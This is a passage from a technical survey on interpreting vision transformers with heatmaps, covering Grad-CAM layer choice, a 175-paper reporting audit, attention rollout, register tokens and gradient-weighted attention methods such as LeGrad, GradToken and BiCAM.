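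The choice of layer also affects comparisons between methods. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) tested Grad-CAM on a small ViT trained on semiconductor wafer maps, with the last encoder layer as the target. Grad-CAM's deletion score was 0.492, against 0.480 for a random ranking (lower is better), and the paper calls its faithfulness on the ViT indistinguishable from random. Attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of all layers, scored 0.221 on the same model.

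If the target was the layer's output, Grad-CAM's worse result is expected from the vanishing gradients and reflects a badly chosen tensor. The description "last Transformer encoder layer" does not specify which of the six tensors was used. The experiment also covered only one layer, so it does not show that Grad-CAM would have matched rollout at a better one.

### What 175 papers reported

To find out how often authors specify these choices, Wall and colleagues searched Google Scholar on 17 April 2026 for papers from 2021 onwards that mentioned both Grad-CAM and vision transformers. They kept about 550 papers that were available from the open-access archive of the main computer vision conferences, the NeurIPS proceedings or the journal *IEEE Access*. They screened these by hand, added earlier work that the papers relied on for their method, and read the 175 that applied Grad-CAM or a closely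 related method to a ViT-based model.

They sorted the papers by what each offered in support of its method:

| Support for using Grad-CAM on a ViT | Papers |
|---|---|
| Cited only methods designed for convolutional networks | 101 |
| Justified the adaptation or traced it to earlier work on ViTs | 26 |
| Cited such work without stating that they used its method | 18 |
| Cited only the pytorch-grad-cam code repository | 17 |
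| Cited nothing | 13 |

Half of the 26 introduced or sufficiently specified an adaptation of their own, and the other half adopted one of those. Six of the 13 adaptations work on token features and seven on attention maps, so "Grad-CAM" can refer to quite different calculations even within the best-documented group. Wall and colleagues still could not establish the exact tensor in five cases from this group. In one of the five, Xue and colleagues explain a lung nodule classifier by averaging the gradient over each token's coordinates, which gives one weight per token instead of one per channel, and then adding up the weighted tokens. Taken literally, that sum leaves one number per coordinate and no patch axis, and the paper does not explain in detail how it was turned into a heatmap.

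In 135 of the 175 papers, the heatmaps served only as illustrations. Another 17 used them for quantitative analysis, and 23 used them in a working system, for example to select patches or start a segmentation. Failing to report the layer is a bigger problem in a working system, because the choice of layer affects the system's output as well as the figure.

The audit's three sources leave out specialist journals in fields such as medical imaging, and its keyword search misses papers that describe the method in other words. The coding required judgement where descriptions were vague. The broad definitions included Swin transformers, whose last layer is a sound target, and gradient-free relatives of Grad-CAM. Wall and colleagues assessed the papers but not their code, and they did not test any heatmap for faithfulness, so the quality of the documentation does not establish whether a heatmap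 is correct. The counts are based on citations and justifications, which only indirectly indicate whether a reader could reproduce a particular figure. Still, with 101 papers in the largest group, modest coding errors would not change the overall picture.

### What a paper needs to report

From the audit, Wall and colleagues derive a list of details without which a reader can't reproduce a heatmap:

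1. The tensor and the block that supplied the activations.
2. The number whose gradient the authors took, such as the score of a named class, and whether they took it before or after softmax.
3. The way they turned gradients into weights, including the tokens or other dimensions over which they averaged.
4. The way they combined attention heads and layers, if the method uses more than one.
5. The tokens they removed, and the way they arranged and enlarged the rest to fit the image.

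A short description of how the heatmap was made is enough, for example: "Grad-CAM for the raw score of the predicted class, at the first layer normalization of block 12, with gradients averaged over the 196 patch tokens, the class token removed, negative sums set to zero, and the 14 by 14 map rescaled to 0–1 and enlarged bilinearly." It would also be useful to report the raw minimum and maximum, because rescaling hides them.

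A citation can replace the description only if the cited work fixes all of these choices. Citing the original Grad-CAM paper is not enough because it does not fix them for a ViT, and citing pytorch-grad-cam is not enough because it leaves the target layer to the user. Wall and colleagues also ask that the claim fit the tensor. A map of the class token's attention supports a claim about where that token drew information, which differs from a claim about the features in a patch.

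### Choosing the layer with a test

Running a localization or faithfulness test on each candidate heatmap and keeping the best is better than choosing by eye, but the best layer can differ from test to test. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, found this when they tuned BiCAM, a method related to Grad-CAM that multiplies the class token's attention by gradient-weighted values in each block and sums the results over the last few blocks. They varied the number of blocks for ViT-B/16 on the Pascal VOC 2012 images. Faithfulness here is the difference in area between the two patch-removal curves, so higher is better.

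| Blocks included | IoU with the object | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Last 1 | 0.149 | 0.350 |
| Last 4 | 0.209 | 0.457 |
| Last 8 | 0.370 | 0.463 |
| All 12 | 0.284 | 0.475 |

The heatmaps localized best with eight blocks and were most faithful with all twelve, although the faithfulness scores differ little (0.463 and 0.475). The trade-off was larger for a second setting, which controls how evenly the method spreads the attention weights. Raising it from 2 to 3 improved faithfulness from 0.463 to 0.490 but cut the IoU from 0.370 to 0.206. Su and Luo kept eight blocks and a setting of 2, which localized best.

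BiCAM's ranking against other methods also depended on the choice of blocks. Its published IoU on Pascal VOC is the same 0.370, which suggests that Su and Luo tuned and evaluated on the same images. AG-CAM, the closest competitor, scored 0.356, which is higher than the 0.284 BiCAM would have scored with all twelve blocks.

Choosing a layer by localization has a further drawback when the purpose is to check whether a model uses the object at all, because picking the layer whose maps best cover the object favours the conclusion that it does. A faithfulness test avoids this bias, but its result depends on how patches are removed. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 papers on CAM-style methods and found that they often measured faithfulness, localization and robustness under different protocols. A paper's claim to have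 chosen the best layer therefore means little unless it names the test and the test was run on images kept out of the final comparison. Even then, the test identifies the layer that works best on average, which may not be the best for the photograph in the figure.

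## Raw attention maps and attention rollout

A ViT computes its attention weights on every forward pass, so a user can turn them into a heatmap without taking a gradient or choosing among feature tensors. A raw attention map shows the weights of one layer, usually the last. Attention rollout multiplies the weights of all layers together to estimate how much information from each input patch reached the class token.

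### How to read a raw attention map

In a class-token model, the class token's row in a head's attention matrix holds 197 weights that add up to one. The user drops the weight that the class token gives itself and turns the other 196 into an overlay, as for Grad-CAM. If the user averages the twelve heads of the last block, the value for patch $j$ is

$$m_j = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{h=1}^{12} A^{(12,h)}_{0j}.$$

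Darcet, Oquab and colleagues credit DINO, a ViT trained without labels, with popularizing these maps (*Vision Transformers Need Registers*, 2023). DINO's last-layer attention often highlighted coherent parts of a scene, and researchers used it to build methods that find objects without annotation.

Averaging over heads can hide a specialized head. If one head puts 48% of its weight on a patch and the other eleven put none there, the average is 4%, which is less than a patch gets when all twelve heads give it 5%. Showing each head separately avoids this, but the reader then has twelve maps and no way to tell which mattered for the prediction.

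A model without a class token has no class-token row to use as a heatmap. For Swin, *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis et al., 2026) averages the rows of all tokens instead. The resulting map shows how much attention each token receives on average from all tokens, rather than from a class token alone.

As with Grad-CAM, rescaling hides the size of the values, so a map whose values range only from 0.45% to 0.55% still fills the whole colour scale.

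### What the weights leave out

For a single head, and leaving out the projection that joins the heads, the last attention step updates the class token as follows:

$$\mathbf{z}'_{\text{CLS}} = \mathbf{z}_{\text{CLS}} + \sum_j A_{0j}\,\mathbf{v}_j ,$$

where $\mathbf{v}_j$ is the value vector of token $j$. A raw map shows only the weights $A_{0j}$.

A patch's contribution depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. A patch with a weight of 0.5 and a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.05. A patch with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 2 adds a vector of length 0.2, which is four times as long, but the patch looks five times fainter on the map.

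A last-layer map omits everything the class token accumulated in the first eleven blocks, which is contained in the term $\mathbf{z}_{\text{CLS}}$. The token behind a bright cell may also hold content from elsewhere in the image, as in late-layer Grad-CAM maps. After the attention step, the MLP and the classification head turn the class token into scores, and they can amplify or discard what a patch contributed.

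Finally, the map does not depend on the class, so an image gets the same map for "Egyptian cat" as for "remote control." Attention weights are never negative, so the map also cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. The usual remedy is to weight the attention by gradients.

### Attention rollout

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) aims to trace attention back to the input in text models. It starts with a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. Above the third layer, the raw attention weights were almost uniform, so the class token's row gave little idea of which words mattered. Others later extended the paper's method to vision models, as the survey *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) describes.

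Rollout treats each attention weight as the proportion of information that passes from one token to another. With $\bar{A}^{(\ell)}$ for the attention matrix of block $\ell$, averaged over heads, it computes

$$\hat{A}^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bar{A}^{(\ell)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(12)}\hat{A}^{(11)}\cdots\hat{A}^{(1)} .$$

The identity matrix $I$ stands for the residual connection, through which each token keeps its own content. The factor of one half makes every row add up to one again. The heatmap is the class token's row of $R$, without its first entry. Some versions omit the one half, including the formula in *GMAR* (2025), which presents a gradient-driven variant of rollout. This makes the values 4,096 times larger over twelve blocks, but rescaling the map to 0–1 cancels the difference. The order of the matrices matters, and the last block goes on the left.

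Multiplying the matrices adds up all the routes from an input patch to the class token, each weighted by the product of the weights along it. Take an image with two patches, P1 and P2, and a model with two layers. In the second layer, the class token's raw attention to (CLS, P1, P2) is (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), so it favours P1 over P2 by 7 to 1. Mixing this half and half with the identity gives (0.6, 0.35, 0.05). Rollout uses these three numbers to weight the mixed rows of the first layer:

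| Token | Weight in layer 2 | Its mixed row in layer 1 (CLS, P1, P2) | Weight times row |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLS | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.36, 0.18, 0.06) |
| P1 | 0.35 | (0.05, 0.55, 0.4) | (0.0175, 0.1925, 0.14) |
| P2 | 0.05 | (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) | (0.0025, 0.0025, 0.045) |
| Sum | | | (0.38, 0.375, 0.245) |

The preference for P1 shrinks to about 1.5 to 1. Because P1's token attended heavily to P2 in the first layer, much of the information the class token later took from P1 had come from P2. This route accounts for 0.14 of P2's total of 0.245. With only two patches, however, the rescaled heatmaps would be identical, because rescaling sets the larger value to 1 and the smaller to 0 in both.

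The same paper introduces attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest amount that could flow between the class token and each input. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, P1 gets 0.3 + 0.35 + 0.05 = 0.7 and P2 gets 0.1 + 0.35 + 0.05 = 0.5, a ratio of 1.4 to 1. Abnar and Zuidema found that flow spreads its scores more evenly over the most attended words, while rollout is more focused. They also report that computation grows with $d\,n^2$ for rollout and $d^2n^4$ for flow, where $d$ is the number of layers and $n$ the number of tokens. For ViT-B/16, these expressions equal about 466,000 and 217 billion.

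To test the scores, they replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" marker and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. Across 2,000 sentences, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for raw attention in the last layer, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. Raw attention in the first layer did nearly as well on this small model, at 0.69. On a larger model trained to classify sentiment, they compared the scores with input gradients on 100 sentences, and none of the three methods had a correlation above 0.14.

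### The assumptions behind rollout

The half-and-half mixture is a convention. The actual shares of the class token that come from the residual connection and from attention depend on the sizes of the two vectors, which vary between models. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, measured those sizes in the last layer of DINOv2, the successor to DINO. Both parts contributed substantially in the three smaller versions, but the residual part dominated in the largest, which has 1.1 billion parameters. Giving attention half the weight in that model's last layer would greatly overstate its contribution.

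Rollout includes the earlier layers that a raw attention map omits, but it still leaves out the value vectors and the MLPs, and it weights every head equally. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention passes information along, not as an exact account of how the model's internal vectors change.

Rollout is still not class-specific. According to *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, it estimates what each token contributes to the class token's pathway, regardless of which class scores highest. *AtMan* (2023) similarly points out that rollout disregards the model's output distribution. Two images with the same attention weights would get the same rollout map even if the model labelled them differently.

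Repeated multiplication tends to blur the map. Each new layer replaces the class token's row with a weighted average of all the tokens' rows from the layer below, so the rows grow more alike with depth. Rollout also needs attention matrices that cover all tokens and keep the same size from block to block. Swin doesn't meet this requirement because it uses local windows and merges tokens. Nishankar and colleagues tested seven transformer models and could apply rollout only to ViT-B/16.

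### Bright spots on the background

Raw attention maps of many modern ViTs have a few very bright cells on empty sky or wall. These cells often coincide with the outlier tokens that can also disturb Grad-CAM maps built on late layers. The class token attends to them so strongly that the rest of the map looks dark after rescaling.

Darcet and colleagues studied these tokens in the largest DINOv2 model, which has 40 layers. Most patch tokens at its output had a norm below 100, but 2.37% exceeded 150, and these outliers had roughly ten times the norm of normal tokens. The outliers became distinct around layer 15, and they appeared only after a third of training. Only the three largest of six model sizes had them. DINO had none, which helps explain why its attention maps looked clean.

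The team also found that outliers hold less information about their position than normal tokens do, and more about the whole image. Simple linear models predicted position correctly for 41.7% of normal tokens and 22.8% of outliers. On a dataset of aircraft types, a classifier was right 17.1% of the time when given a normal token and 79.1% when given an outlier. The team thinks large, well-trained models reuse redundant patches, which closely resemble their neighbours, to store information about the whole image.

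"Vision Transformers Need Registers" fixes this by giving the model dedicated storage, in the form of register tokens that are added to the input sequence and discarded at the output. One register was enough to remove the visible spots, but the paper used four, which added less than 2% to the computation. The long vectors moved from the patches to the registers. DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet rose slightly, from 84.3% to 84.8%.

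Registers had a larger effect on LOST, a method that finds objects using a model's internal features. On Pascal VOC 2007, its score with DINOv2 rose from 35.3 to 55.4, still below the 61.9 it reached with DINO without registers. With OpenCLIP, the score fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1. LOST used OpenCLIP's value vectors, and Darcet and colleagues found outliers in that model's keys and queries but not in its values. A bright spot on an OpenCLIP attention map may therefore overstate what that token passes on to the class token.

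Rollout can either keep such a spot or spread it out. Suppose every token gives one background patch 30% of its attention. If this happens in all twelve blocks, rollout also gives the patch 30%. If it happens only in the last six and the earlier blocks spread their attention evenly, rollout gives the patch about 1%, roughly twice the share of an ordinary patch. Rollout passes the rest of the outlier's weight back to the patches that supplied its content. The second case is closer to OpenCLIP, whose outliers appear only midway through the model.

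### Registers without retraining, and smaller models

The original way of adding registers requires retraining the model. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* traced the outliers in OpenCLIP to fewer than ten neurons in the layer 6 MLP that were consistently active on them. During the forward pass, the researchers copied the highest activation of each neuron in a small set of these to a chosen position and set it to zero elsewhere, which moved the outliers to that position. Moving them into an extra blank token outside the image cleaned up the attention maps without changing accuracy. Setting the neurons to zero everywhere reduced OpenCLIP's ImageNet performance by about 20%, so the outliers seem to serve a purpose in the computation.

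The team also thresholded the averaged last-layer attention maps and compared them with object masks for 4,276 ImageNet images:

| Model | Mean IoU | Pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, no registers | 38.3 | 87.6 |
| DINOv2, trained registers | 33.9 | 91.4 |
| DINOv2, register added afterwards | 38.9 | 87.6 |
| OpenCLIP, no registers | 34.7 | 76.0 |
| OpenCLIP, register added afterwards | 40.0 | 74.2 |

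Cleaner maps did not always localize better. DINOv2 with trained registers had the lowest IoU of the three DINOv2 versions but the highest pixel accuracy. It was also trained separately, so registers may not be the only cause of the difference.

Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the original study on more models. They confirmed its main findings on the largest DINOv2 but also found outliers in small models. OpenCLIP's base version had at least as many as a much larger OpenCLIP model. In the large version of DINOv2, some bright cells on the attention map belonged to tokens of ordinary length. A bright cell therefore doesn't prove that its token is an outlier, so users checking for outliers should also plot token lengths. What causes outliers remains an open question.

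*Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) argues that tokens that attract a large share of attention often reflect structured internal computation, and it reuses them as input for an image generator.

### Does attention explain a prediction?

Language researchers disagree about how far attention weights explain a model's predictions, which bears on all of these maps. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested recurrent models, which read a text word by word and then combine the results in a single attention layer. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should produce a different prediction.

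Attention weights did not consistently agree with gradients, and changing them did not always change the output. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, where 1 means identical rankings, and on a set of newsgroup posts it was about 0.1. In one negative review the model attended mainly to the word "waste", but weights constructed to favour "was" instead gave practically the same output. The correlation rose to about 0.65 on both datasets when the model processed each word separately before the attention layer. Mixing between words before attention may thus be part of the problem, and a ViT's patch tokens have been mixed many times by the last block.

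Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's correlation results convincing but not their experiment with alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen weights for each text separately and left the rest of the model unchanged, so no trained model had produced the new weights. An average film review has 179 tokens and the model outputs one number, which leaves a lot of freedom to find other weights that give the same output.

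Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole models to keep the original predictions while attending to different words. They succeeded, but these alternative weights differed less from the originals than the hand-made ones had. They also tested whether the weights were useful to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative weights. On a set of medical records about anaemia, the alternative weights did as well as the originals. On news articles, equal weights hardly reduced the accuracy of the full model, so attention could explain little there.

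Part of the disagreement is about the word "explanation". Wiegreffe and Pinter hold that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", while Jain and Wallace ask for one that rules out the alternatives. Someone who uses a heatmap to find out what a prediction depended on needs an explanation closer to the stricter sense. Serrano and Smith tested this directly in 2019 by removing words and observing how soon the decision changed. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports that attention combined with its gradient predicted a word's importance better than attention alone.

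*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides of the debate over whether attention explains a model's output rely mainly on experiments, and the recurrent models in those experiments differ considerably from a ViT. Lappe and Giese tested the question on DINOv2 models with registers. They blocked the last layer's attention to either the registers or the patches and compared the class token's attention output with the original. In the two smaller models, including the base size with 86 million parameters, the patches alone reproduced the original output almost perfectly. In the two larger ones, the class token attended more to the registers than to the patches, and the patches alone reproduced the output poorly.

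For one image, the largest model produced a clean attention map, but the vector built from the highlighted patches was practically unrelated to the full output, with a similarity of −0.009. The image still determined the output because the registers draw their content from the patches in earlier layers, but the last-layer map no longer showed which patches mattered. The largest DINOv2 without registers had a similar problem because its class token relied mostly on the residual connection.

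These results come from one family of models and concern only the last layer. For small DINOv2 models, but not very large ones, they support using a last-layer map as a guide to which patches the model draws on. Lappe and Giese recommend building models without registers and without a class token in the hidden layers, though they did not test whether such models would perform as well.

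## Weighting attention by gradients

Neither raw attention maps nor rollout heatmaps change with the class the user asks about. Multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of a class score makes the map class-specific, but requires one backward pass. The methods that do this differ in which gradient they take, what they multiply it by, and how they combine the blocks.

### What the product measures

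In one attention head, the class token receives the sum $\mathbf{o} = \sum_j A_{0j}\mathbf{v}_j$, where $\mathbf{v}_j$ is the value vector of token $j$. The class score depends on the weight $A_{0j}$ only through this sum, so

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{0j}} = \mathbf{g}^c\cdot\mathbf{v}_j, \qquad \mathbf{g}^c = \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial \mathbf{o}} .$$

*GradToken* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives the same relation for the whole attention matrix. The gradient therefore brings in the value vector, which a raw map omits. The product $A_{0j}(\mathbf{g}^c\cdot\mathbf{v}_j)$ estimates how far the score would fall if patch $j$'s term were removed from the sum. It is only an estimate because it assumes the slope at the current weight stays constant as the weight falls to zero.

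Suppose a class token puts a weight of 0.7 on patch P1, which shows a dog, and 0.1 on patch P2, which shows a cat:

| Patch | Attention | Gradient for "dog" | Product | Gradient for "cat" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.35 |
| P2 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.05 | 2 | 0.2 |

On the raw attention map, P1 is seven times as bright as P2 for both classes. The product of attention and gradient is larger at P1 for "dog" and at P2 for "cat".

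Most methods set negative products of gradient and attention to zero to show what supports the class, as Grad-CAM does with its ReLU. Zeroing also helps when a method multiplies matrices across blocks, because two negative entries along one route would otherwise multiply to a positive one and look like support.

### The generic rule

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, keep rollout's idea of tracing attention through all blocks but replace the plain attention matrices with gradient-weighted ones. For a ViT-B/16 the procedure is:

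1. Run the image through the model and store every attention matrix, then backpropagate the score of class $c$ to get a gradient for each entry.
2. Start a 197 by 197 relevance matrix $R$ as the identity, since each token holds only its own content before the first block.
3. In each block, multiply gradient and attention entry by entry, set negative products to zero and average over the heads.
4. Multiply the result by the running matrix $R$ and add the product to $R$.
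5. After block 12, take the class token's row, drop its first entry and reshape the rest into a 14 by 14 grid.

Steps 3 and 4 are

$$\tilde{A}^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{h=1}^{12}\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^{(\ell,h)}}\odot A^{(\ell,h)}\Big), \qquad R \leftarrow R + \tilde{A}^{(\ell)}R ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Adding to $R$ instead of replacing it accounts for the residual connection. Chefer and colleagues use the gradient to weight the heads because heads differ in importance and a plain average would distort the map.

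To see the update at work, take the "dog" products above as the second layer of a two-layer model with one head. The class token's row of $\tilde{A}^{(2)}$ is then 0.7 for P1 and 0 for P2. In the first layer, let the class token's row be 0.06 and 0.02, and let P1's row be 0.05 for itself and 0.4 for P2. The final relevances are

$$\text{P1: } 0.06 + 0.7\,(1 + 0.05) = 0.795, \qquad \text{P2: } 0.02 + 0.7\times 0.4 = 0.30 .$$

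Most of P2's relevance arrives through P1, whose token had absorbed content from P2 before the class token drew on it.

Each gradient already covers everything that happens between its block and the output, so the matrix product counts the later block's influence twice on a route through two blocks. Rollout does not have this side effect. The double counting makes the heatmap depend on the scale of the class scores. Doubling all the scores would not change their ranking, but it would double every entry of $\tilde{A}$. The two relevances would become 1.66 and 1.16, and the ratio of P1's relevance to the other would fall from 2.7 to 1.4. When the entries are small, the single-block terms dominate and the effect is minor.

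### Models with two kinds of tokens

Chefer and colleagues designed the rule to cover models that combine images with text. In VisualBERT, image and text tokens form one sequence with ordinary self-attention, so the rule applies unchanged, with a single matrix $R$ for both.

LXMERT, a model that answers questions about images, keeps the two kinds of tokens apart and lets each draw on the other through co-attention. The method then tracks four matrices. $R^{tt}$ (text to text) and $R^{ii}$ (image to image) start as identities, while $R^{ti}$ and $R^{it}$ start at zero because neither kind of token has yet seen the other. When the words attend to one another, the method updates $R^{tt}$ as before and also adds $\tilde{A}R^{ti}$ to $R^{ti}$, since a word that draws on another word picks up the image content it has gathered. When the words draw on the image, the updates are

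$$R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + (\bar{R}^{tt})^{\top}\tilde{A}\,\bar{R}^{ii}, \qquad R^{tt} \leftarrow R^{tt} + \tilde{A}\,R^{it} .$$

The bars mark a normalization that subtracts the identity from the matrix, scales each row of the result to sum to one, and adds the identity back. Gradient weighting makes the accumulated values small, so without this step each token's own content would outweigh everything it gathered from the others. LXMERT's class token is part of the text, so its row in $R^{ti}$ is the heatmap over the image.

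An encoder-decoder model needs fewer matrices. In the object detector DETR, an encoder processes the image, and a set of query tokens, each representing one possible object, then attends to the encoder's output through cross-attention. The image tokens never attend to the queries, so the second update is unnecessary. Row $j$ of the query-to-image matrix is the heatmap for detection $j$.

Chefer and colleagues tested the parts of the rule by turning DETR's heatmaps into object masks and measuring their average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.2. The full rule scored 13.1. It scored 11.7 without the normalization, 11.5 without the two self-attention factors in the $R^{ti}$ update, and 0.1 when each update replaced the old matrix instead of adding to it. On LXMERT, the first two changes made little difference, which they attribute to the model receiving only 36 preselected image regions as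 input.

### Attention Guided CAM

Leem and Seo (2024), in *Attention Guided CAM* (AGCAM), set out to remove the bright background spots that rollout and relevance methods inherit from attention. They blame the softmax, which exaggerates the largest scores in a row. Raw scores of 6, 3 and 2 become weights of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. AGCAM puts the raw scores through a sigmoid instead, which treats each one separately and gives 0.998, 0.953 and 0.881. The model itself still runs with softmax. With $S_0$ for the class token's row of raw scores, the heatmap is

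$$L^c = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h}\sigma\big(S_0^{(\ell,h)}\big)\odot\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\alpha^{(\ell,h)}\big) .$$

Unlike the gradient in the generic rule, $\alpha$ follows the class token from the output back to block $\ell$ through the MLPs and residual connections but skips all later attention steps. It therefore measures only what the class token took directly from the patches in that block. AGCAM then adds up the blocks' contributions, so the scale of the class scores no longer affects the relative brightness of patches.

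Adding a constant to every score in a row changes the sigmoid values but leaves the softmax weights, and therefore the prediction, unchanged. If the three scores were 1, −2 and −3, the model would behave identically, but the sigmoid would give 0.73, 0.12 and 0.05. Leem and Seo take the gradient with respect to the softmax weights and argue that it approximates the gradient with respect to the sigmoid map. Their proof assumes that softmax and sigmoid have about the same slope. This assumption fails badly for a class token that spreads its attention evenly over 197 tokens, where the softmax slope is about 0.005, while the sigmoid slope at a score of zero is 0.25. It is therefore safer to read AGCAM as a class-specific gradient map modulated by the attention scores than as a measure of contribution. AGCAM can still rank patches well, since it beat rollout on Leem and Seo's pixel-removal test.

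### LeGrad

Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024), in *LeGrad*, leave attention weights out of the product altogether and use the positive part of the gradient as the heatmap. They also change the score. For each block $\ell$, LeGrad averages the block's output tokens and applies the model's final classifier to the average, which gives a separate score $s^{\ell}$. The gradient of $s^{\ell}$ passes back through only that one block. With $H$ heads, $N$ tokens and $L$ blocks, patch $j$ receives

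$$E_j = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell}\frac{1}{HN}\sum_{h}\sum_{i}\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial s^{\ell}}{\partial A^{(\ell,h)}_{ij}}\Big) .$$

LeGrad highlights a patch if the score would rise were tokens to attend to it more, regardless of how much they attend to it now. A patch with a weight of 0.01 and a gradient of 2 outranks one with a weight of 0.5 and a gradient of 1, although the second contributes 25 times as much by the gradient-times-attention product. LeGrad thus measures how sensitive the score is to attention on a patch rather than how much the patch contributes. This keeps background tokens that attract attention regardless of the prompt from lighting up, unless the score is also sensitive to them. Bousselham and colleagues report that these tokens appear as bright spots in heatmaps built on attention weights, including those of the generic rule, but not in LeGrad's.

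They tested the design on the large ViT-L/14 by removing the least important regions first. A version with neither the ReLU nor the per-block scores had an area under the accuracy curve of 47.8. Adding only the ReLU raised this to 49.3, adding only the per-block scores raised it to 52.0, and adding both raised it to 54.5. The per-block scores helped more than the ReLU, but the model never computes them when it classifies an image. Vilas and colleagues found that classes become readable from tokens only gradually with depth, which suggests that the scores from early blocks mean little.

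### GradToken

Cheng and colleagues trace the lack of class-specificity in raw attention to the class token's query, which mixes information about every class in the image. GradToken replaces that query with its gradient. For head $h$ of the last block, it computes

$$\mathbf{G}_h = \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial \mathbf{q}_h}, \qquad M_{h,i} = \mathbf{k}_{h,i}\cdot\mathbf{G}_h ,$$

where $\mathbf{q}_h$ is the class token's query and $\mathbf{k}_{h,i}$ is the key of patch $i$. Working out the derivative shows what a bright patch means:

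$$\mathbf{G}_h = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_j A_{0j}\,(u_j - \bar{u})\,\mathbf{k}_j, \qquad u_j = \mathbf{g}^c\cdot\mathbf{v}_j,$$

where $\bar{u}$ is the attention-weighted average of the $u_j$. The gradient points towards the keys of attended patches that support the class more than average. A patch is bright when its key resembles theirs, even if it contributes almost nothing itself. The flank of a dog can light up because its key resembles that of the head, which helps with localization but weakens the link to what the prediction used.

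GradToken then multiplies the result by $B$, the average patch-to-patch attention of the first eleven blocks, and combines the heads as $\frac{1}{12}\sum_h \mathrm{ReLU}(B M_h)$. This gives each patch a weighted average of the values of the patches it attended to. Rollout passes relevance in the opposite direction, from a patch back to its sources, so multiplying by $B$ is more like smoothing. This step raised the mean IoU on ImageNet-Segmentation from 58.3 to 68.2, and Cheng and colleagues show it filling holes in the middle of objects.

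### BiCAM and signed maps

BiCAM, which Su and Luo published in March 2026, sums over the last eight blocks of a ViT-B/16 and never cuts negative values:

$$M_j = \sum_{\ell=5}^{12}\sum_{h}\alpha^{(\ell,h)}_j\,\big(\mathbf{v}^{(\ell,h)}_j\cdot\mathbf{g}^{(\ell,h)}\big), \qquad \alpha^{(\ell,h)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(S_0^{(\ell,h)}/T\big).$$

The expression in brackets is the gradient with respect to the attention weight, so at a temperature $T$ of 1 each term is the gradient-times-attention product for the class token. On Pascal VOC, raising $T$ from 1 to 2, the value Su and Luo use, increased the IoU from 0.105 to 0.370 and the faithfulness score from 0.447 to 0.463. As in AGCAM, most of the gain in localization comes from using attention weights that differ from the model's own.

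A positive-only map shows patches that play no part in the prediction and patches that count against the class as equally dark, while a signed map distinguishes them. In Su and Luo's photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the signed map for "tusker" (a kind of elephant) has positive values on the elephant and negative values on the zebra, and the map for "zebra" has the reverse. When a model gives a plainly visible object a low score, a signed map can show whether the object's patches offer little support or something else in the picture lowers the score.

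The negative half is less reliable than this example suggests. Su and Luo compared it with the outlines of the objects the query did not name. The IoU was 0.259 on Pascal VOC and 0.114 on COCO, another collection of everyday scenes. For the positive half, compared with the outlines of the named objects, it was 0.370 and 0.297. Su and Luo also caution that a negative value marks a direction in which a tiny change would lower the score. This does not mean that the elephant's score would rise if the zebra were removed from the picture.

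Signed maps need a colour scale centred on zero. The usual rescaling to 0–1 moves zero to a different place on every map. If the values run from −1 to 0.2, a patch at −0.3 becomes 0.58 and is counted as part of the object at a threshold of 0.5. Su and Luo used this rescaling on ImageNet, where BiCAM covered 93% of the object area but only 59% of the area it marked belonged to the object. They attribute the low precision to the broader coverage of signed maps.

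They also propose using the ratio of positive to negative values to detect adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to fool the model. Three kinds of attack raised the ratio by 0.61 on average, and the change separated attacked from clean images with an AUROC of 0.80, where 0.5 is chance. But calculating the change requires the clean version of the same image, which someone screening incoming images would not have.

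The methods differ as follows:

| Method | Gradient with respect to | Multiplied by | Combination of blocks | Negative values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic rule | Attention weights | Attention weights | Matrix product with identity | Set to zero in each head |
| AGCAM | Class token's attention weights | Sigmoid of raw scores | Sum | Set to zero in each head |
| LeGrad | Attention weights, using each block's own score | Nothing | Average | Set to zero in each head |
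| GradToken | Class token's query in the last block | Keys | Smoothing with earlier attention | Set to zero in each head |
| BiCAM | Class token's attention output | Values and softened attention | Sum over the last eight | Kept |

### What stays heuristic

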